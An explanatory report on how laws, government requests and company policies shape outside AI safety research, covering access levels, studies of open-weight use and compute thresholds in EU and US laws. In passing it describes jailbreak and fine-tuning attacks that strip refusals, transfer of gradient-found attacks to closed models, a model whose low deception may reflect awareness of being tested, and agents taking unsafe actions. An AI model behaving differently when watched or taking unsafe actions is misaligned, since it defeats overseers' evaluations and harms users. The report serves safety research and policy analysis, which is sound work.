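# How AI regulation affects safety research outside the AI companies

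## What is outside AI safety research, and how can a rule affect it?

AI safety research is the study of how AI models can fail or do harm, and how to prevent it. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outside researchers work at universities, nonprofits and civil-society groups, or on their own, and they mostly study models that somebody else built. Their work therefore depends on how much access the developer gives them, and governments can require the developer to give more or less.

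Outside safety research falls roughly into four kinds, though one project often mixes several. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation. A researcher can record those numbers while the model gives true and false answers, then look for a pattern that distinguishes the two. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites work that used similar tools to find internal representations of "lying" and "honesty". Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weak points. For example, a red-teamer may look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets ChatGPT to answer a question OpenAI trained it to refuse.

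Evaluation measures what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test models, often under contract and before release. One of them, Apollo Research, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before launch and raised the concern that the model's low rates of deception might be partly due to its awareness of being tested. Public-interest auditing examines how a system already in use treats people. New York City requires bias audits of the software that employers use in hiring decisions, so an auditor there might compare how a program scores different groups of applicants. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system can pass simple statistical tests of discrimination and still reason in a biased way.

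### Open-weight models, closed models and levels of access

An outside researcher's options depend first on access to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, examine its internal workings and change it. The weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's v3, are free for anyone to download, even if the developer doesn't release the training data and code. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps control of the weights, and users can reach the model only through a website or a programming interface (API).

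Researchers who download a model's weights also need hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a laboratory running the largest Llama 3.1 model on its own hardware needs at least $200,000 worth of Nvidia chips, or $300,000 at the model's original numerical precision, before paying for servers. The estimate for DeepSeek v3 was at least $256,000. Renting hardware is often easier, and some small models run on a personal computer. A downloaded model stays the same, whereas a developer can change a hosted model without notice and leave outside researchers unable to repeat earlier experiments.

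Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate, published by Mozilla in September 2026, that the gap is just over four months. If that is right, researchers who work on open weights study models close to the frontier, though those models lack the filters, tools and monitoring of a commercial product.

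There are several levels of access between the chat window and a full copy of the weights. The table lists them, mainly using categories from Casper and colleagues and from Charnock and colleagues.

| Level of access | What the researcher gets | What the researcher can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The public product, with its filters on and limits on use | Try jailbreaks by hand; audit what ordinary users see |
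| Black-box access through an API | Automated queries and their outputs | Run large test sets; search for jailbreaks by program |
| Black-box access with extras, often before release | A version without refusal training, filters switched off, or the model's raw written reasoning | Estimate what the model could do if its safeguards failed |
| Grey-box access | Some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | Measure behaviour more precisely; guide attacks by those probabilities |
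| White-box access on the developer's servers | Any procedure the researcher wants to run, but no copy of the weights | Do interpretability work, strong automated attacks and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) |
| Full weights | A copy | All of the above, without asking anyone, for as long as the hardware lasts |

The step from black-box to white-box access matters most. With black-box access, a researcher has to guess which inputs to test, because there are far too many to test them all. Casper and colleagues report that black-box testing is unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. White-box access supplies gradients, which show how a small change to the input would push the model toward or away from a given answer, so the researcher can calculate some of what they would otherwise have to guess.

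White-box access usually requires the weights, but under structured access the developer can keep them and still give a researcher the access a study needs. Casper and colleagues call the most generous form "de facto white-box" access. In their comparison, it permits every technique that works on the model itself, short of copying it. A rule that keeps weights private therefore does not have to end white-box research. Whether it does in practice depends on what access developers offer. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that external evaluators often still had only black-box access.

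Researchers disagree on some of the boundaries between levels of access. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on a researcher's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues place it at the white-box levels. A contract or statute that promised "grey-box access" could therefore be read as either including or excluding such fine-tuning.

The time available and the information evaluators have about how the developer built and tested the model limit a study as much as the depth of access does. Casper and colleagues call this information "outside-the-box" access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities.

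### Five routes by which a rule reaches research

Rules for AI seldom have outside researchers as their main target. They reach them all the same, by five routes.

1. **A rule can limit the release of weights.** A government might demand a licence before a developer publishes a model above some level of capability or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it). Outside researchers then lose white-box work on that model, unless the developer offers structured access. Copies already in circulation stay there.

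2. **A rule can limit who may use a closed model,** by nationality, by employer or by a list of approved names. The US directive of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, worked this way. The loss falls mainly on black-box research, since few outsiders could see inside those models to begin with.

3. **A rule can place duties on people who train or modify models.** Legislators usually write these duties (documentation, risk assessment, incident reports) with large companies in mind. But a university group that fine-tunes a model to strip out its refusals, a standard way to learn what the safeguards hold back, is also modifying a model. Whether the duties reach that group depends on the thresholds in the law and on any research exemption, a clause that frees research or research institutions from them.

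4. **A rule can make testing legally risky.** Good-faith red-teaming looks much like an attack. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven major developers and found that none gave comprehensive protection to outside testers. Terms of service prohibited much safety testing, under threat of account bans or legal action. People who test ordinary software for security holes have more cover: company promises not to pursue them, settled customs for reporting flaws, and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. Such a promise or legal rule is a safe harbour. Without one, some researchers may drop lawful projects out of fear, which is a chilling effect and hard to count, because a study that nobody ran leaves no record.

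5. **A rule can require access or pay for it.** Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, without defining the word. A government can also buy computing time for researchers, which matters given the hardware costs above.

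One law can affect outside research in several ways at once, helping it in some and hindering it in others. The EU AI Act places duties on developers and also creates a power to access their models, so its net effect on research depends on both.

### Law, government request and company policy

People often use "regulation" to mean any restriction that involves a government, even indirectly. A law has a published text and applies to everyone it describes, and those affected can usually challenge it in court. A government order binds the company that receives it, and the public may never see the reasoning. An informal request is not formally binding. The developer sets company policy itself, through its terms of service, its choice of approved users or its contracts with evaluators.

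News reports easily confuse a company's own policy with a government request or ban. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests new models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month, which sounds like company policy. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that the US administration had asked both companies to hold back new models until US authorities had reviewed them. It added that Anthropic had earlier kept its latest Mythos model from the institute without giving a reason. In October, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* also attributed that refusal to the American request, and reported that Washington had reversed course after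 lobbying by a British minister. LBC used both "ban" and "asked" to describe the request.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026 was similarly unclear. OpenAI said that it had limited the preview to a small group of partners because the government asked, and that it did not want this to become the default. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* reports that the government approved the partners' names, while The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* reports that OpenAI shared them with the authorities. Only the first account gives the government a veto. By July, the government was deciding who got early access to the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to CNBC's sources as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary.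 *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded", so a company may reasonably doubt the White House's description.

A government may also intervene for reasons other than safety. The White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Officials worried about security, but also that more users would leave too little computing capacity for the government. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports this, citing the Wall Street Journal.

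Some tight restrictions on outside researchers come largely from the companies themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its internal models: Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR, an evaluator that had already investigated a security incident at the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found that OpenAI could withhold information from Apollo for reasons including intellectual property, and would choose which staff Apollo could speak to. Transluce had access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved in advance.

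These distinctions matter when someone blames regulation for a lost research project, because the loss depends on what access the researcher would have had otherwise. An interpretability group that cannot look inside a closed model has usually lost nothing to a law, since the developer never offered that access. Sometimes a rule and a company's decision both play a part. The June directive covered foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off everyone else because it could not reliably separate the two groups. The remedy also depends on the cause. Researchers can ask a legislature for an exemption from a statute, but only the company can change its terms of service, unless a law overrides them. If the restriction comes from an unpublished request to a company, researchers have no text to contest. The effects of a law are also easier to study than those of a private phone call to a company, because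 a law has a start date and defines whom it covers. This makes it possible to compare research before and after the law, or between people it covers and people it doesn't.

### The case for broad access and the case for limits

Advocates of broad access argue that a company testing its own product has a conflict of interest, because it has reasons to stop looking for flaws early. Stanford HAI argues that outside testing keeps developers from being the only judges of their own work. No company employs more than a fraction of the field's thousands of specialists, and an unexpected flaw may turn up only when someone with an unusual background tests the model. Better access also reduces false negatives, where tests miss a dangerous ability. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a March 2024 letter asking for a safe harbour for outside testing. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in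 *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, add that if today's models are fairly safe and later ones will not be, now is a low-risk time to learn, and restrictions would waste it.

People who favour tighter limits can accept nearly all of this and still think the risks are too high. Once a developer publishes weights, nobody can recall them, so the effects of a single bad decision spread everywhere and last indefinitely. Kembery and colleagues present this argument alongside the one for access, and add that when anyone can run a private copy, governments can no longer see who is using the model and for what. Access to closed models carries risks too. A malicious evaluator with a version that refuses nothing could use it to plan a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak ways around a safeguard. On this view, each extra person with access adds a small chance of a very large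 loss, but contributes less to the research once a few competent teams have done the main tests.

People in both camps have something to gain. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many safety worries are sincere, but that the large American laboratories raising them also face cheaper open-weight rivals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* lists researchers from Apollo Research, whose business is evaluation, among its authors. These interests justify checking both camps' arguments, but not dismissing them.

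Much of the disagreement is about whether one can separate the research from the danger. Charnock and colleagues think developers can likely manage the security risks of deeper access with structured access, confidentiality agreements and on-site work, though they concede that some of the technical tools are still too slow or cumbersome for reliable use at scale. Even if those tools improve, they mostly help a few vetted teams see more. They do little for unvetted graduate students, and the argument from numbers depends on people like them. RUSI accepts that reasonable arguments support tiers of access, and asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and how someone denied access can appeal. Kembery and colleagues complained in 2024 that, with a few exceptions, the evidence on how much harm or benefit each kind of access brings was theoretical.

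## How much does outside research depend on the access it gets?

The most direct evidence comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examines what researchers do with a model's weights that they could not do through an API. It covers eight families of open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3, and Alibaba's Qwen. For each family, the sample included the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract, up to 100. This produced 557 papers from 2019 to 2024, or 516 without duplicates. In 258 of the 557, the researchers used a model in a way that required its weights.

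For comparison, the team reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models, nearly always GPT-4 or Claude 3, and found that 137 had used one. They then sorted the researchers' uses of models into eight kinds. Five are impossible without the weights, two are mostly impossible without them, and the eighth, prompting, needs only a chat window or an API.

| Use | What the researcher does | Does it need the weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
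|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further for a task or subject | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Inspects parameters, activations or other internals | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Shrinks the model so that it runs on less hardware | Yes | 27% |
| Modification | Changes the model in some other way, such as editing a layer | Yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Adds general knowledge from a large body of text | Yes | 8% |
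| Combination | Merges models, or parts of them | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measures how the model runs on particular chips or devices | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | Sends inputs and studies the outputs | No | Left out |

Many papers did more than one of these things, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The closed-model papers were much less varied. All 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 prompted the model in some way, and none fine-tuned it. The other eight closed-model papers fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, and the team had to search for them separately.

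Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted an open model, because researchers can prompt a closed one just as well. The 67% figure is therefore the share of research needing weights that involved fine-tuning. It doesn't show how much work would stop if weights became unavailable, or what share of all research needs them. Dividing 258 by 557 doesn't give that share either, since many of the other 299 papers mentioned a model without using it.

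The sample also covers far more than safety. One team taught models more Chinese characters, and another built a system for diagnosing skin diseases. But some of the papers are safety research that seems very hard to do without access to model weights. Researchers in Singapore found a few layers in Llama-2 and Mistral that mattered most for safety, and edited them so that the models resisted jailbreaks while still handling ordinary requests. Another group used a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time, and one type of image broke its safety guardrails.

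"Mostly" in the table reflects the limited fine-tuning and examination that some companies offer through an API. When the CSET team checked OpenAI's version in June 2025, a customer could upload 512 megabytes of training data and adjust a handful of settings, but could not see what changed inside the model. Such access was still enough for one group to show that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a few harmful examples weakened its ability to refuse dangerous requests.

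OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It changed the service twice while Miller and colleagues were working, and halved the data limit during that time. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used self-serve fine-tuning could no longer start after 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot begin new jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI cited no law or government request for the change. Outside researchers who want to repeat the GPT-3.5 experiment on a newer OpenAI model will need a special arrangement with the company. Otherwise, they will have to use an open-weight model.

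### How much safety research is in the exposed fields?

In a 2026 count of safety research, a language model read the titles and abstracts of all papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. It labelled 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. The yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 papers. Alignment training, or research on making models behave as their developers intend, has 457. Adversarial robustness, or research on making models withstand hostile inputs, has 298, and red-teaming has 286. There are 199 papers on safeguards and 164 on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise models on work they cannot easily check. The other 11 subfields have 267 papers in total, including 55 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

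These figures allow a rough estimate of how much safety research depends on white-box access. If every interpretability paper needs to see inside a model and no other paper does, the share is 657 of 2,328 papers, or 28%. There is a good case for adding alignment training, which usually changes the weights, and this raises the total to 1,114 papers, or 48%. Adversarial robustness may also belong, because many of the strongest attacks use gradients. Including it brings the total to 1,412 papers, or 61%.

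The answer depends heavily on which subfields one counts, and even a perfect count would measure how much research is exposed to a loss of access, which is different from how much would be lost. A researcher who loses one model may switch to another, keep using a copy downloaded earlier, or train a small model from scratch. Some papers also come from inside the companies, whose employees keep their access even if outsiders lose theirs. Google DeepMind researchers led 42 of the papers and were authors on 107. The calculation also errs in the other direction, because it counts some red-teaming and safeguards papers as unexposed even though they need gradients or fine-tuning.

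The compilers also checked who writes the papers. MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, led 48 and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led 46, though the compilers used a looser standard for crediting papers to Mila than to the companies. Many authors have no visible link to the safety community. In 2019, five of nine safety papers had a connection to an organisation or funder on the compilers' list, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The compilers think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which is too few to change the overall pattern. An access scheme for well-known safety organisations would probably leave out most of the people now writing these papers.

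Conference papers are an unrepresentative sample of the field, however. The count leaves out preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears. It includes only nine papers on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and five on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw. The boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects such as fairness is also unclear, and the 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS. The share for safety research as a whole could easily be higher or lower than 48%.

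### What access do researchers ask for?

A smaller and older study, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), recorded how researchers got access to the models they studied in 66 safety papers.

| Research area | All papers | Openly available model | API | Model built by the researchers' own organisation | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
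| Alignment | 19 | 8 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

None of the alignment or interpretability papers relied on an API alone, which supports counting both subfields as exposed in the estimate above. Evaluation was the only area where researchers often relied on queries alone. Among the 18 papers by academics, ten used only openly available models and five used only an API.

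Bucknall and Trager's sample leans towards company research. In April 2023, they started with papers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller safety groups, then added papers that cited them. The field is now much larger and probably more academic.

They also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said they often chose projects according to what access was available. One wanted to study how models change under fine-tuning but had no practical way to do the fine-tuning. The largest open models were too expensive and complicated to work with. Another said their lab had skipped whole projects and "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations".

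The lab did other research instead, so the loss was the difference in value between the project it wanted to do and the one it chose. That difference could be large or close to nothing. Counting papers would not measure it, because the lab published something either way.

Eight of the 12 complained about missing information. In one published case, a researcher tried to explain a model's odd behaviour by its training with human feedback, meaning people's ratings of its answers. He later learned from several sources that the model had not been trained that way, so his explanations were wrong. Open weights only partly solve this problem. None of the eight model families in the CSET study came with its original training data, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that weights alone do not let anyone reproduce a model's training from start to finish.

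Interpretability researchers wanted the most access. One told Bucknall and Trager that the work currently required "everything", including full access to the code, though another thought some experiments could run without revealing the model's parameters. Researchers who evaluate behaviour were less concerned about access, and said that anyone with API access could still do plenty of easy, useful work. They expected this to change as models became more capable and the list of worrying behaviours grew.

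### Can an audit rely on queries alone?

Casper and colleagues think that a rigorous audit needs more than queries, even for a model that the public will only ever use through an API. Their basic argument is that an auditor can prove that a model fails by finding one failure, but cannot prove that it won't fail even after a million clean answers.

They illustrate this with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model gives different answers to liberals and conservatives. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering, and may miss it by choosing the wrong ones. With access to the model's internal activations, the auditor can train a small program to predict the user's politics from them. If the program fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't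 tailor its answers to them. This is stronger evidence than many transcripts that show no pandering, although a better program might have succeeded.

Query-only audits have practical problems. An auditor who sees a harmless answer may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter caught the request. A developer that knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor limited to queries also can't test whether fine-tuning would bring back a dangerous ability that safety training has only suppressed, which matters a great deal if someone might later steal or publish the weights.

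*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that queries are easy to repeat, the same test works on any kind of model, and the results show how the system behaves in use. Black-box access also creates fewer risks than sharing a model's internals. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks.

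The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because one is about the access an audit cannot do without and the other is about the access that would make it rigorous. Both imply that losing black-box access does the most damage, since it ends the audit. How much an auditor loses without white-box access depends on how good the white-box tools are, and in 2023 they were not very good. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees was fairly confident that no interpretability method could yet support confident claims about safety. Fine-tuning and gradient-based attacks were already useful by then, so the case for deeper access did not rely on interpretability alone, but part of it depended on future progress.

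### Can researchers use older or smaller models instead?

The main counterargument is that outside researchers don't need the newest closed models. They can download and study an open-weight model that, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is less than a year behind.

There is good evidence that outside researchers can do some useful safety research without access to the largest closed models. In 2023, most interpretability researchers had to work on tiny models because their methods did not work on large ones, so poor access to the largest models was not yet holding them back. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open model's gradients, then trying the same text on the closed models. The fine-tuning experiment that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals also worked on Llama-2. When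 another team taught models made-up facts of the form "A is B", both GPT-3 and the open Llama-1 failed to infer that B is A.

Outside researchers have difficulty studying behaviour that only the strongest models show. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviewees raised this. One was studying how models keep track of variables, such as which word the user has said x stands for. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models struggled, and the researcher wondered whether it was worth studying the mechanism in a model that could barely do the task. Open models have improved enormously since then, so this example is out of date, but the same problem can return with each new ability and last for as long as open models lack it.

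*AURA-Eval* (2026) tested 20 models on 1,249 items as agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Some items offered a safe way to do what the user asked, and others did not. The models took far fewer unsafe actions when a safe way existed, but even the frontier models still took them when there was none. A researcher with access only to open-weight models could have discovered this weakness, and one of the frontier models, GLM-5.1, was itself open-weight.

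*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) compared four closed models: GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each had to make deployment decisions and could first look up safety evidence, at a cost. The models checked more often when the possible harm was severe and less often when checking cost more. The stated chance of a problem had surprisingly little effect, as raising it from 10% to 70% changed how often they checked by at most 21 percentage points. Overall rates of checking differed widely between models, with Opus checking almost every time and o3 least often. A researcher with access only to o3 would have learned something about what influences these models but got a very poor estimate of how often Opus checks.

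OpenAI plans to remove o3 from its API on 11 December 2026, about three months after that study appeared. Once it does, nobody will be able to repeat the o3 part of the study.

Failure rates differ even more between open-weight and closed models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) put 72 models in charge of a robotic carer. The median rate of safety violations was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. A researcher who tested only open-weight models would therefore have overestimated the typical rate for closed models threefold. Age also matters, as an old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, had a violation rate of 93.3%, about the same as the worst open-weight models.

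Open models are sometimes safer than closed ones, so researchers can't treat results from open models as an upper limit on how often closed models fail. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. Open-weight models made serious errors in 4.2% to 7.7% of cases, compared with 20.6% to 20.9% for the closed models that took the most aggressive approach. Those figures depend on an automatic scorer whose judgments doctors might dispute, and the two studies tested different tasks on different models. Still, the figures make it doubtful that any fixed correction could convert an open model's failure rate into a closed model's.

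On this evidence, different models often fail in the same ways, but often at different rates. A researcher can therefore learn a lot from an open-weight model about whether agents misbehave when every available option is unsafe. But a hospital has to test a particular closed model to find out how often it will make a dangerous mistake. API access is enough for this, as long as the company allows the tests and keeps the model available.

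There is much less evidence about how access affects interpretability research, since all four studies measured behaviour. If a university group finds the pattern of activations that goes with lying in Qwen, someone still has to examine Claude's activations to learn whether Claude has a similar pattern. Outside researchers can build and test their methods on open models, but they depend on the developer to find out whether the results hold for a closed one.

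### Is a shortage of computing power the bigger problem?

Outside researchers also complain about cost. A PhD student developing evaluations told Bucknall and Trager that API experiments get expensive when they need enough samples for statistical significance. OpenAI subsidised access for some researchers at the time, but the discount may not have been large enough. The fine-tuning researcher found that a free model download is of limited use to a lab that cannot afford to train the model.

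A model stored at the usual precision takes two bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. A model with 70 billion needs about 140 gigabytes, and fine-tuning can take several times more. Most of the models in the CSET sample fell within this size range. The largest open models are much bigger, which is why Solaiman and colleagues put hardware costs at $200,000 and up.

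Some of the CSET results may reflect this shortage. Only 8% of the weight-dependent papers continued a model's general training, which takes a lot of data and hardware, while 67% did the cheaper kind of fine-tuning. Miller and colleagues suspect cost is part of the reason but don't claim to have shown it. The shortage may also help explain why 27% of the papers were on compression, since much of that research aims to make models run on equipment that ordinary labs can afford.

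This evidence doesn't settle whether lack of access or lack of hardware limits more research. Bucknall and Trager heard more about access than about budgets, which is unsurprising because they were studying access and asked their interviewees about it. The answer must also vary by project. Owning more chips doesn't help a group inspect the activations of a closed model, because it needs the developer's permission. But a group that wants to fine-tune the biggest open-weight model already has permission and may lack only the hardware, which public computing programmes try to provide.

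A shortage of hardware also changes which kinds of access a researcher depends on. API models run on the developer's machines, so a lab with little hardware can study a huge closed model for the price of the queries. The same lab gains almost nothing from the published weights of a model too large for it to run, and their removal would barely affect its work. But its research would suffer straight away if it stopped getting new open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small enough for it to run.

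## Do laws written for AI developers apply to universities and nonprofits?

Which AI laws apply to a lab depends largely on its computing budget. The EU and three US states have passed laws for developers of powerful models, and all four base coverage on training compute. The US thresholds are far beyond any university's budget. A well-equipped lab could train a model that crosses the EU's lowest threshold, so the EU's exemptions matter more.

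| Law | When it applies | What triggers it | Exemptions for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | About 10^23 FLOP and release on the EU market; extra duties above 10^25 | Models built solely for scientific research; lighter duties for open-source models |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | None |
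| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Academic research at universities in New York State; the Empire AI consortium |
| Illinois' SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Same as California | None |

### How much computing do the thresholds allow?

Suppose a university lab trains a language model from scratch on 64 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the lab gets 40% of that speed. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, which gives:

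64 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

| Threshold | Compared with the lab's run | Time needed on the same 64 chips | Chips needed to reach it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (EU, general-purpose model) | 1.5 times as large | 45 days | About 96 |
| 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) | 150 times as large | 12 years | About 9,600 |
| 10^26 (California, New York, Illinois) | 1,500 times as large | 124 years | About 96,000 |

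The lab is below all three thresholds. Another 15 days of training would take it past the first, but no plausible extension would take it past the other two.

The 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the Act. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds that figure and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose however much compute went into it, and an unusually versatile model might qualify with less.

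The Commission raised the figure after a public consultation. Its earlier list of examples had included several smaller models that academic groups and research nonprofits had trained purely for research, and it decided that these were not typical of the models the Act should cover. That decision shows that the Commission wanted to avoid covering ordinary academic models, though it doesn't exempt universities as such.

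### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains, or starts to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

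A frontier developer of any size has three main duties. When it releases a model, it must publish a short report with details such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is at imminent risk. It must not mislead people about catastrophic risks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments.

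Many research universities take in well over $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. That puts them above SB 53's revenue threshold, which isn't limited to income from AI. The law still doesn't cover them, because they don't train models with 10^26 FLOP. A small nonprofit that trained such a model would have the three basic duties but not the others.

New York's law uses the same two thresholds and is the only one of the three with a clause on universities. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* summarises the clause as an exemption for accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. The text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is narrower, because it exempts accredited institutions "in New York State", and only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. Columbia would qualify, but on a literal reading Princeton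 and MIT would not, even if they released a model to users in New York. An independent nonprofit in Manhattan would not qualify either, unless it came under the separate exemption for Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power to research institutions.

These gaps have no practical effect while the threshold stays at 10^26, but if New York lowered it, the clause would determine which researchers had duties.

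Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first to require independent safety audits. The audits begin in 2028 and apply only to large developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no university clause, and its definition of a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", as New York's does. Nonprofits and private universities are clearly "persons" under that wording, but state universities may not be, because they belong to the government.

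The main civil penalties in New York and Illinois apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. They can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A smaller developer would still have legal duties but would not face those fines.

The thresholds may change. Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and it must consider the views of academics and open-source developers. SB 53's preamble also says that smaller developers' models may eventually pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. But the department can only recommend changes, and it is instructed to keep the law aimed at the frontier, so the threshold could rise if the frontier moves up.

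### Europe's exemptions for research and open-source models

The EU AI Act has a much broader research exemption than any of the US laws. Article 2(6), in AGORA's copy of the Act, excludes models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption applies whether the researcher works at a university, a nonprofit or a company, and it has no compute limit, so even a very large model could qualify.

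The exemption applies only while research is the model's "sole purpose". A university that trains a model to study deception is exempt while it uses the model for that study, but not if it later installs the same model on the student help desk. The university may also have placed the model on the market without publishing it, because the Commission counts some internal uses as placing on the market, including those that affect people's rights. Sorting applications for admission would probably be one of these uses.

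According to *Recital 25* on the AI Act Explorer, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the rules don't apply to research on a future product until the developer puts the product into service or on the market. Under the recital, an ordinary AI product doesn't become exempt because a scientist uses it, so OpenAI keeps all its duties when a psychology lab runs experiments on ChatGPT.

A general-purpose model outside the research exemption brings duties for its "provider", usually whoever develops it and places it on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists them:

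- keep technical documentation for the AI Office
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used in training
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

Open-source providers are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, because published weights reveal little about that data. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model free of charge.

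Many academic licences fail that test. The Commission gives "research-only use" as an example of a disqualifying restriction. A dual licence that is free for academics but paid for companies also fails. A provider can still verify users' identities for security, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. It can also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety.

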